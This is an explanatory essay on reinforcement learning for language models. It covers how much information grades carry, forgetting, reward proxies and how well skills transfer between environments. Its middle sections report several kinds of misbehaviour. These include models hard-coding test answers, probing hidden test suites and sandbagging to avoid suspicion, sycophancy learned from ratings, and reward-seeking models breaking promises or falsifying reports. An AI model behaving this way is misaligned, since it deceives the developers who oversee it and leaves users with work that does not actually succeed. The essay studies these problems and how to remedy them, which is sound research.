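Ord counts information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a token can supply at most that much to an untrained model. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11. Ord puts it at about 3 for most of pre-training, because by then the model can predict much of the text from its context.

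A pass-or-fail grade supplies far less. If the model's pass rate is p, the average information in a grade is at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail grade supplies an average of 1 bit at a pass rate of 50% and about 0.14 bits at 2%. At 2%, a success supplies 5.6 bits but occurs only once in 50 attempts on average, and each failure supplies 0.03. The average is the same at 98% as at 2%, so grades also become uninformative as a model gets good. At 99% they supply 0.08 bits, which Ord sees as a problem for developers who need very reliable models.

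To compare the information in a grade with that in a written trace, we need an estimate of how many bits each token of human reasoning carries. The competition solutions that Chandra and colleagues used had a perplexity of 4.00, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits per token.

| One item of 10,000 tokens | Most it can supply | Per token |
|---|---|---|
| Written trace, at 2 bits per token | 20,000 bits | 2 bits |
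| Attempt with a pass-or-fail grade, 50% pass rate | 1 bit | 0.0001 bits |
| Attempt with a pass-or-fail grade, 2% pass rate | 0.14 bits | 0.000014 bits |

Attempts of 10,000 tokens are no longer unusually long. DeepSeek-R1 initially used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, and about 23,000 by May 2025. Ord guesses that software tasks that take a person an hour and a half require a million tokens, so one bit per attempt works out to a millionth of a bit per token.

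To check his estimate of 3 bits per token, Ord divides GPT-4's storage capacity by its number of training tokens, using rough figures for both, and again gets about 3. But the same division for Llama 3 70B gives 0.075, so that model cannot have kept close to 3 bits from each token. If we count only what Llama 3 70B can store, the gap at 10,000 tokens shrinks from 30,000:1 to 750:1, which is still large.

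Dwarkesh Patel makes a related argument about *bits per sample*. Information per unit of compute equals the number of samples per unit of compute times the bits in each sample. Long attempts reduce the first factor, but Patel focuses more on the second. Suppose a model has to complete "The sky is" and gives "blue" a probability p of 0.001%. Next-token training shows the model the right word, which provides −log₂ p, or 16.6 bits. If the model instead guesses and a grader marks the guess right or wrong, the grade is almost always "wrong" and provides 0.0002 bits on average.

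Patel assumes that every tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same compute, so most of the compute needed to raise it from 0.001% is spent where grades supply almost no information. He thinks this helps explain the success of self-play in games, where an opponent of equal strength keeps the pass rate near 50%. On average, the right answer supplies at least as much information as a grade, because anyone who knows the answer can work out the grade. His formulas seem to imply the opposite for pass rates above 50% because they compare the surprise of one outcome with an average over two.

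### Few bits, but useful ones

Ord and Patel both accept that reinforcement learning works. Ord points out that his figures are upper limits, and that much of the information in web text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is of little use. He guesses that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth but loses breadth. One DeepMind program, for example, was superhuman at Go but could not play tic-tac-toe.

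In one run from *LoRA Without Regret*, by the company Thinking Machines Lab, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, so the grades supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The lab predicted that if the model learned no more than that, a small set of added parameters should be able to hold it. As predicted, training 3 million added parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion in the model. By the same count, all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, about 5.3 million attempts, supplied less than a megabyte.

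In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters (26 bytes). Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. The comparison is imperfect because the fine-tuned model imitated the dataset's solutions, while the other trained on its own attempts. Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already had the knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Llama models needed updates about ten times as large, and all the tests were in mathematics.

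By contrast, the 50 human solutions in Du and colleagues' experiment contained more than 250,000 bits, at 2 bits per token, but improved the model very little. The two results aren't exactly comparable because the models and tests differ, but the number of bits is clearly a poor guide to how much a model improves.

It is a better guide when the thing to be learned is arbitrary. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports small memorisation experiments in which supervised learning needed two episodes, while reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward needed more episodes as the problem grew, almost in proportion to its size. No strategy helps a model guess an arbitrary fact such as a phone number, and much of what a company knows about its own suppliers is similarly arbitrary.

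Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a similar case on a synthetic benchmark about diagnosing faults in AI training runs. Fine-tuning on 1,200 correct demonstrations brought the score on hard questions to 0.785, while 15 steps of reinforcement learning moved the base model only from 0.311 to 0.314. Running 60 steps of reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning added only 0.22 points out of 100, which could be chance. Most of the remaining mistakes were the same in every attempt, so those attempts received identical grades. The reinforcement learning runs were short, but in this case the model learned something from the demonstrations that it did not learn from reinforcement learning.

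### Smaller changes to what a model knows

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel has since suggested that a low information rate may be an advantage, because the model changes only as much as it needs to succeed and keeps the rest of what it knows.

There is good evidence that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the model lost much less of its earlier ability with reinforcement learning. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities on the new task had moved from the original model's. It accounted for 71% of the variation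 in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a toy image problem. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation was 0.52, which would account for about 27% of the variation.

Reinforcement learning seems to protect a model's abilities because it trains on text close to what the model would have written, not because it supplies few bits. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods, and the two that used the model's fresh attempts preserved its abilities about equally well, although only one also learned from failures. In the toy problem, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Self-distillation usually supplies text close to the model's own, but experts' traces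 seldom do.

Patel also cites the "incredibly sparse" updates of reinforcement learning, which leave most parameters unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to a number format that rounds very small changes to zero. With a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

### One task, hundreds of attempts

Mechanize assumes 64 attempts at a task in each of five training runs. Those attempts yield at most 320 bits, or 45 if the pass rate stays at 2%, while a single reading of a 10,000-token trace supplies 20,000 bits. Reusing a task therefore still supplies far less information than the trace, but it saves human time because each further attempt requires only compute. The attempts also change as the model does, so their grades continue to reflect its current mistakes.

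Patel sees the same repetition as a drawback. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he contrasts a student, who does a textbook problem once or twice, with a model that attempts it hundreds or thousands of times. Repetition also helps only up to a point. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* warns that repeated reinforcement learning on one problem often leads a model to memorise the answer.

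Deployment data show the opposite pattern, with little reuse and enormous volume. If programmers accepted 30% of Cursor Tab's suggestions, each response would carry up to 0.88 bits, and 400 million requests a day would supply up to about 350 million bits. That daily total is about 66 times the total for all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, though many of the responses provide the same information.

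### Why copying one's own successes does worse

A denser signal is not always better. Developers can let a model attempt each task, keep the attempts that pass, and fine-tune on those, so that every token becomes a target. In many experiments, this does worse than policy gradients, the family of methods that includes group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

One explanation is that the extra targets are mostly noise. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce everything in a successful attempt, including phrasing that had nothing to do with the success. Policy gradients concentrate on what distinguishes success from failure. Suppose a model begins all eight attempts at a problem with "Let me think", and two of them succeed. Fine-tuning on the two successes makes the phrase more likely. Under GRPO, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The eight advantages sum to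 zero, so the updates to the phrase cancel out.

The puzzle also depends on counting the same information twice, because the model wrote those tokens itself and only the grade came from outside. Morris and colleagues put the relevant information in k attempts at k × H(p) bits, where p is the pass rate, however long the attempts are. At a 2% pass rate, training on one successful attempt gives the model 10,000 target tokens, but selecting that attempt from about 50 supplies only about 5.6 bits. That is about 0.11 bits per attempt, slightly less than the 0.14 bits available when the failures are used too.

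Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared the methods directly, training Qwen3-4B-Base on 73 counting problems that it sometimes solved.

| Training | Correct on 300 test problems |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Fine-tuning on successes collected once | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning in three rounds, with new successes each time | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 77.8% |

Chaudhry tried nine settings for the first kind of fine-tuning and only one for GRPO, so poor tuning doesn't explain the gap between them. Collecting new successes closed about 30% of the gap. However, fine-tuning kept every success, which filled its training data with easy problems. In a related run, only 595 of 7,961 examples came from hard problems, where GRPO made most of its gains.

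Other studies find almost no gap. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that training only on correct attempts is a surprisingly strong baseline, and that GRPO's main advantage comes from discarding problems on which every attempt gets the same grade. Chaudhry notes that the study collected new attempts at every round. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that training on fresh successes behaved much like GRPO. The similarity makes sense because, if each success has a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 0, the policy-gradient update is exactly the fine-tuning update on fresh successes.

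Noise from irrelevant tokens therefore can't be the whole explanation, since fresh successes contain just as many of them. But incidental wording varies between fresh attempts, so its effects on the model tend to cancel over time. When a model reads the same successes four or eight times, it learns their incidental wording too. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own ungraded answers made it worse at following instructions, apparently because each finite batch pulled it slightly away from where it started. So the puzzle is mainly about stale successes. It's harder to say how much failures add, because Chaudhry's GRPO runs used them but also refreshed their attempts 300 times, compared with three for the fine-tuned model.

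### Between one grade and a target per token

Developers can get more than one bit from an attempt. A 10-point rubric has 11 possible scores and can carry up to 3.5 bits. A label that identifies the first mistake in a 20-step solution, or says there is none, has 21 possible values and can carry up to 4.4 bits. Ord notes that a finely graded reward could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could use more than a few.

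The added information also has to be accurate. In the memorisation experiments, rewarding intermediate steps failed completely. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for long command-line tasks, describes training that rewards parts of an attempt only for measurable progress and ignores failures caused by the environment.

A stronger model can supply a score for every token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token. Thinking Machines Lab first trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the same level in fewer than ten steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. Training on 5,120 attempts at a single problem brought the copy close to its teacher's level. Reinforcement learning had already done the search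 that produced the teacher, so the experiment shows that a good strategy takes little compute to copy once some model has found it. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) recommend single rewards for models able to explore and token-level teaching for the smaller models that will be deployed.

Self-distillation needs no stronger model, so all its new information comes from the added context, such as a user's reply. A 15-token complaint, at 3 bits per token, supplies about 45 bits, even if the method spreads those bits over a 10,000-token response. That is far more than a thumbs-down supplies and far less than a written trace does.

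### The four sources compared

The table combines these counts with results from the earlier experiments. All the human times are estimates. The figure for tasks assumes that the whole price pays for expert work at $150 an hour.

| Source | Signal per item or attempt | Human time per item | Reuse | Main source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' written reasoning | About 20,000 bits for a 10,000-token trace (estimated from a measured perplexity) | About 10 hours (estimated) | A few passes, after which the model becomes overconfident (measured) | Unfamiliar wording; paraphrases by a model taught more (measured) |
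| Reasoning inferred from text | The text's own bits, plus at most 2 for choosing among four thoughts (calculated) | Almost none, because the text already exists (estimated) | Up to 32 thoughts per document (measured) | Wrong reasoning that still fits the text (frequency unknown) |
| Designed environments | At most 1 bit per pass-or-fail attempt, and 0.14 at a 2% pass rate (calculated) | 1 to 13 hours per task (estimated) | About 320 attempts per task (estimated) | Faulty tasks and graders; 82 of 138 audited coding tasks had faults (measured) |
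| Deployment data | At most 0.9 bits for an accepted or rejected edit (calculated); about 45 for a short reply (estimated) | Seconds of a user's time (estimated) | Little, since Cursor collects new responses for each update (reported) | Unclear reactions; about half of first replies gave relevant, specific and usable feedback on a real problem (measured) |

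## Do the rewards measure what their designers want?

Designers want programs that work and advice that helps, but they can rarely measure either directly during training. Instead, they reward a stand-in, such as passing a set of tests or getting a thumbs-up from a user. Training then favours whatever scores well on the stand-in, including behaviour the designers did not intend. Random errors in a grader tend to cancel out over many attempts, but errors that follow a pattern do more damage because a model can learn to exploit them.

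### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Suppose a model has to write a function that counts the working days between two dates, excluding public holidays. The grader tests the function on three pairs of dates and gives a reward of 1 if all three answers are right. The model could work out the holiday rules, which is fiddly. But it can also read the test file, so it could instead write a function that recognises the three pairs and returns their stored answers. That function would fail on other dates but earn the same reward as a correct one.

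Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at a problem, trying to solve it in 60 and copying the answers in four. Ten attempts pass, so the formula from *DeepSeekMath* gives each pass an advantage of +2.32 and each failure −0.43.

| Approach | Attempts | Passes | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 60 | 6 | −0.15 |
| Copying the answers | 4 | 4 | +2.32 |

The update makes copying much more likely. It also makes the six honest successes more likely, but it has a larger effect in making the 54 honest failures less likely, so the model tries to solve the problem less often. Suppose the model eventually copies in 60 of 64 attempts, and two of the other four succeed honestly. The pass rate has then risen from 16% to 97%, while the share of attempts that produce a working program has fallen from 9% to 3%. A developer who tracked only the pass rate would conclude that the model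 had improved.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists things that current models routinely do to score well, including hard-coding test answers, training on the test set and playing down problems. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports experiments in four environments with deliberate loopholes, including a misleading metric and a reward the model could tamper with. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

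Builders usually hide the tests for this reason, but a capable model can look for them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol behaved when tested by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite, and METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model in that test setup. In another case, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would have looked suspicious. Around the beginning of 2026, Barber and Denain judged that models were getting better at not hacking rewards. The METR result came a few months later, so the improvement either didn't last or didn't reach every model.

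### Learning to agree with the user

OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. User ratings had contributed to the problem. Most users probably rate responses sincerely, and a slight preference for praise would do little harm in a single conversation, but training applies that preference repeatedly.

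Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this kind of drift with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if a response has some trait, such as flattery, and 0 if it doesn't. Let T be the share of responses with the trait, and let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of a response. One update then changes the share by

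ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

If 40% of responses flatter the user, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.06 and that of all other responses by 0.96, the share rises by 2.4 points. If flattering responses kept the same relative advantage for 50 updates, their share would reach about 99%. (The full equation has a second term for traits whose measurement changes as the model does, such as patterns inside the network.)

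Training reinforces any trait that goes along with high reward, whether or not anyone meant to reward it, so even a perfectly accurate grader can encourage sycophancy. Soubki and colleagues demonstrated this by training a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. In each question, the user passed on someone else's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The researchers then tested the model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. If at least half of the suggestions in training had been right, the model followed almost every wrong one in the test.

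Copying a suggestion that is right half of the time may well have beaten such a small model's own attempts at (36 + 22) × 6. A model that can do the sum has much less to gain from copying, so the result probably exaggerates the danger in arithmetic. The result is more worrying for work where the user is usually right and the model is still weak, because agreeing would earn a high score for a long time before the model learned to do better. Even users who aren't vain or careless can approve of bad work. The simulated customers in Kongsilp's experiments sincerely thanked agents that had failed them, because they couldn't see the failure.

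### From reward hacking to reward seeking

A model that copies answers from a test file may have learned only that trick, or it may have learned more broadly that scoring well matters more than doing what the developer asked. Anthropic examined this in a November 2025 study of models that learned to hack rewards during production reinforcement learning. According to Højmark and colleagues, training on overt reward hacking made models misbehave on prompts unlike those in training, as the models came to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

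They also describe a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions explicitly allow the shortcut. Taking it is then no longer against the developer's wishes, so the model is less likely to learn disobedience along with it. Inoculation reduced the wider misbehaviour but did not reliably remove it, and Dubiński and colleagues later found that common remedies can hide the problem until a particular context triggers it.

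Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI directly study the broader tendency, which they call reward seeking and define as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A model might skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about rewards. A reward seeker under a good grader might never cheat, so observing good performance is not enough to identify one.

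Their method is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. For example, a programmer can build a list in Python with an ordinary loop or with a compact one-line form. Neither is more correct. The experiment goes like this:

1. Have a language model write thousands of articles, memos and manuals about a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards the compact form and users prefer loops.
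2. Train one copy of the model under study on these documents. Train a second copy on documents in which the preferences are the other way round.
3. Give both copies ordinary programming tasks and measure R, the share of programs that use the compact form.

The measure of reward seeking is

gap = R(grader rewards compact, users prefer loops) − R(grader rewards loops, users prefer compact)

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows users. The grader and users must have opposing preferences, because when the researchers changed a model's beliefs about only one party, it tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing. The researchers put the beliefs into documents because a capable model may distrust a strange claim in its prompt or recognise it as a test.

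They applied the method to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, all from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. The documents covered the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap between the grader and each of the other three grew from the earliest version to the latest. The gaps among the other three hardly changed, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

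A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

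| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewards task completion changed its behavior little. It became much more honest when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, even though in that scenario OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. Its honesty therefore depended on what it thought the grader was checking. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave similar results.

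Reward hacking appears to strengthen the tendency to favour the grader. Redwood Research supplied a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned in training to edit the test files. Its average gap in favour of the grader on list style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents mentioned none of the tricks these models had learned, which suggests that the models had learned more than the tricks themselves.

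The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce the effect by comparing Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning, but found no sign of it. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result may mean only that the model didn't absorb the documents. Olmo 3 is still the model whose training outsiders can inspect most fully, but it probably went through much less reinforcement learning than o3. Reward seeking may emerge only after a lot of such training, or only with certain graders, but one positive run and one null result aren't enough to tell which.

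### What more environments might teach

Companies such as Mechanize want thousands of varied environments, so that models learn general ways of solving problems instead of tricks that work in only one environment. But reasoning about the grader is also a general strategy. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward seeking.

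Suppose a developer runs a million training attempts, divided evenly among environments. With ten environments, each gets 100,000, which is plenty for the model to learn the ways of one spreadsheet program or code repository. With 10,000 environments, each gets only 100, so the model has little chance to develop a skill that is useful in just one of them. In both cases, all million attempts give the model practice at predicting what the grader checks.

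*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, works this out in a toy model. If p is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about its reward, the average reward in an environment is

p × S + (1 − p) × L

S is the average reward when the model reasons about the reward, and L is the average when it relies on skills specific to the environment. Reward seeking spreads while S is larger than L and stops spreading if L catches up. Under the essay's assumptions, reward seeking becomes dominant once the number of environments passes a threshold. The rarer reward seeking is at the start, the higher the threshold, and the relation is roughly linear on a log-log scale. Making reward seeking rare before training would therefore delay it, but training on enough different environments could still make it dominant.

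*Physics of RL* calls several of these assumptions strong and unrealistic. In particular, it assumes that reward seeking starts with an advantage and carries over between environments at least as well as other skills. A reader objected that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of reading instructions carefully or checking one's work, the habits that builders of varied environments hope to teach.

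Reward seeking has an edge over honest general skills mostly because graders have faults. If every grader rewarded exactly what its designer wanted, a model would gain little from thinking about graders instead of tasks, except perhaps where the instructions were vague. If one in ten environments has a faulty grader, a model that looks for faults is rewarded for it a tenth of the time. The prediction therefore means that careless graders become more dangerous as the number of environments grows, but it is not a reason to give up on variety. The o3 results can't test this, because the researchers compared stages of one run and did not vary the number of environments.

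### Right answers with invalid steps

Even a grader with a perfect answer key can reward bad reasoning, because it checks only the final answer. Written reasoning is usually hard to check automatically, but *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial word problems for which a program has a record of every quantity and what it depends on. One problem asks for the number of organs in a salt marsh, given facts about its manatees and their glands. The program can check both the arithmetic in each step and whether the step uses the right quantities. A step fails if it adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands, even if both are 21.

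The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid solutions. On new problems of that size, nearly every correct answer came with valid steps. On the hardest problems, with 23 operations, the model answered 58% correctly, but 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid steps. More than half of the invalid traces had no mistakes in form or arithmetic and failed only because they used a wrong quantity, which a person skimming would easily miss.

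Out of 100 such problems, a grader that looks only at answers would reward 58 attempts, about 18 of which contain a faulty derivation. Some of those 18 reached the right answer by luck, since the problems use arithmetic with only 23 possible results, and a model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. This model had seen only valid examples and had no incentive to cheat. Invalid steps became common simply because the problems were harder than its training data. Reinforcement learning also works mostly on problems that are hard for the model.

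### How well the remedies work

Environment builders mainly test a grader, look for hacks, repair it and test again. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) gives a rare public account of this process. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to interview other models and discover hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded the auditor for how concerning its findings looked, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings. They then planted a behaviour in the model under investigation and gave a simple yes-or-no reward, and the auditor learned to announce conclusions it hadn't established.

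The third version of the reward worked better. A judging model compared two investigations of the same target and chose the better one, and half of the training cases had nothing planted in them, so false alarms no longer earned a higher reward. The auditor's quality score reached 72.7, above the 68.0 of Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, and its score for avoiding false alarms was 99.6. Its scenarios also became more realistic, although no separate reward targeted realism, so a trait that spreads unintentionally can be desirable. The judge is still a proxy for what the designers want, and the auditor might find its weaknesses in a longer training run. The auditors that had exploited the earlier rewards stood out when the researchers had a model summarise 81,000 transcripts and grouped the summaries by strategy. The one trained on the yes-or-no reward had become aggressive and manipulative,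 and the one rewarded for concerning findings often pressured its targets to confess.

Rewarding steps as well as answers addresses the invalid derivations directly. Zhang and colleagues found that it reduced reward hacking in their controlled arithmetic experiments, but their program had access to every correct step. Outside such problems, a person or a model has to judge the steps, and in *PRO-Step* two models hardly agreed about which thoughts had contributed anything. The judge also has to check that each step uses the right quantities. On the hardest of the word problems about manatees, a judge that checked only form and arithmetic would approve more than half of the invalid traces.

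A third remedy is to keep some checks out of training. In the working-days task, the developer could hold back 20 further pairs of dates. A program with three stored answers would fail all 20, and a growing gap between the pass rates on the training dates and the held-out dates would reveal the hack. If the developer added the held-out dates to the reward, they would stop being an independent check. Held-out checks catch this kind of hack well, but they are less reliable against reward seeking. Højmark and colleagues describe models that recognised a test of reward seeking and sided with the users because they expected the test to reward it.

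Developers may also be able to predict trouble before a run. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they can make a useful forecast by measuring, just before reinforcement learning, how common a behaviour is and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. With a single constant fitted on one run, the predicted gains on the components of the reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The same method predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. In the working-days example, a developer could sample 64 attempts, notice the four copied answers and fix the grader before training. The method covers only behaviours that somebody has thought to measure.

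Expert review can find the others, but it is expensive. If a hack appears in 5% of attempts, an expert who reads three attempts has a 14% chance of seeing it, and one who reads 60 has a 95% chance. At 15 minutes each, 60 attempts take 15 hours and cost $2,250 at $150 an hour, which is more than most tasks cost to create. A developer can afford this for each kind of environment but not for every task. Review is probably most valuable early in a training run, when a hack is common enough to find but has not yet displaced honest attempts.

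### Does written reasoning avoid the problem?

Supervised fine-tuning on an expert's solution involves no grader for the model to deceive. The designers still rely on a proxy, though, because they assume that text by a good reasoner will teach good reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues tested how much the content of reasoning traces matters by damaging the traces in various ways before training. The table shows the share of correct final answers.

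| Training traces | Problems of familiar size | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| 10% scrambled | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 27.8% |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 17.4% |

The model trained on lightly scrambled traces did as well as the one trained on valid traces, although none of its own traces passed the check. The model trained on traces from unrelated problems still answered most familiar problems correctly, mainly short ones, although the steps it wrote were unrelated to the question. It scored 17.4% on the hardest problems, close to the score from always answering zero.

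A developer who buys experts' reasoning and judges it by test scores could therefore pay for bad traces without noticing, especially if the test resembles the training data. Similarly, in the NVIDIA experiment with human solutions, traces with wrong final answers worked as well for training as the others did.

Models also copy the form of their training text. When the training traces included unnecessary calculations, so did the model's solutions. A concise solution is therefore weak evidence that a model worked out which calculations it needed, because it may just have learned to write concisely. Similarly, a model trained on the reasoning of experts who pause to check their results could learn to write that it has checked a figure without getting better at checking.

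One clear advantage of imitation is that it reproduces a flaw at roughly the rate at which the flaw appears in the examples. If 5% of an expert's programs contain a shortcut, about 5% of the model's will too, whereas reinforcement learning would increase the share if the shortcut scored well. But most developers use reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, so the examples determine which habits the model has when reinforcement learning begins. In Soubki and colleagues' simulations, a trait could not spread if no response had it at the start. Careful written examples might keep a shortcut rare, but that gives limited protection. A shortcut that appears in one attempt in a thousand will turn up in about one in sixteen groups of 64 attempts, and over thousands of tasks that may be often enough for it to spread.

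## Do skills from simulated tasks carry over to other work?

Even with perfect graders, a model can practise only the tasks that people have built, and they can't build tasks for every job. Developers are betting that a model trained on checkable tasks in thousands of environments will be able to learn an unfamiliar job within a session.

Patel sets out the optimists' reasoning in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, though he doesn't share it. He estimates that the sample efficiency of models in training, meaning how much they improve from a given number of examples, is about a millionth of a person's. But a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. A user depends instead on how fast the finished model learns within a session, and that has been improving. Optimists also point out that several language processing problems once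 thought fundamental disappeared when developers trained larger models on more data.

Sceptics expect training on simulated tasks to help a model mainly with similar tasks. They think a model that has repaired ten thousand programs in training will be good at repairing programs and perhaps at other work in a terminal, but a developer who wants it to run a warehouse will need to train it on warehouse tasks.

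### Checkable but not repeatable

Reinforcement learning needs a result that someone can check. Patel adds that the work must be "grindable", meaning a developer can start thousands of attempts from the same state. Models need many attempts because they learn so little from each one, and the group-relative method can compare attempts fairly only if they all start from the same state.

Patel came to this condition by asking why models had been slower to learn to operate a computer than to write code. He thinks repeatability is an underrated part of the answer. Checking whether an order went through is easy, but a thousand agents can't all practise the same checkout on the real Amazon site. It also matters that pre-training includes less good visual data than text and that video quickly fills a model's context.

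| Work | Time until the outcome is known (rough estimate) | Can a developer rerun it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a program | Minutes | Yes, in thousands of identical containers |
| Ordering something on a website | Minutes | Only in a replica of the site |
| Winning a court case | Months or years | No |
| Building a business | Years | No |

How quickly work gives feedback is a separate issue from whether it can be rerun. Educating Silicon ranked fields by how fast and cheap their feedback is, but day trading, another of Patel's examples, can't be rerun even though it gives feedback within hours. A developer can replay yesterday's prices, but those prices won't change in response to the model's orders.

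When a task can't be rerun, it is hard to learn which action mattered. If a lawyer wins a case, the reason may be her brief, a witness or the judge. A law firm could stage mock trials with simulated jurors, but the model would learn what persuades simulated jurors, which may not persuade real ones.

Patel expected computer use to improve quickly once models could build accurate copies of applications themselves. It has improved, and Anthropic's results page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer. The score doesn't show how much these copies contributed. It does suggest that the obstacle is temporary where engineers can copy the software, although they can't copy a court or a market in the same way.

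### Training in one place and testing in another

For work that can't be rerun, the bet depends on transfer from work that can. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured transfer directly. They trained Qwen2.5 models in one environment at a time and tested them in all five. WebShop is a simulated online store, and SearchQA poses questions to answer with a search engine. TextCraft involves crafting items as in the game Minecraft, ALFWorld sets household chores, and BabyAI is a simple grid world. These are the gains, in points, for the model with 7 billion parameters:

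| Trained in | Gain in that environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

After practicing in one environment, the model gained an average of 41.5 points there and 3.4 points in the others. A model less than half its size, with 3 billion parameters, gained 3.3 points in unfamiliar environments, so the larger size hardly helped skills carry over.

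Some of the effects behind these averages were large. Practice on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the store's search box, while the trained one had learned to search for the important details. Practice in BabyAI cut the WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the model came to depend on the list, which hurt it in WebShop.

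Skills carried over much better within an environment than between environments. Training on only the easier WebShop tasks raised the score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. A model could also learn one environment after another with little forgetting. When a model trained on WebShop was then trained on TextCraft, its WebShop score slipped only from 86.5 to 86.3, and it scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly better than a model trained on TextCraft alone. So even if skills carry over poorly between environments, a developer can keep adding new kinds of work, provided someone can build an environment for each.

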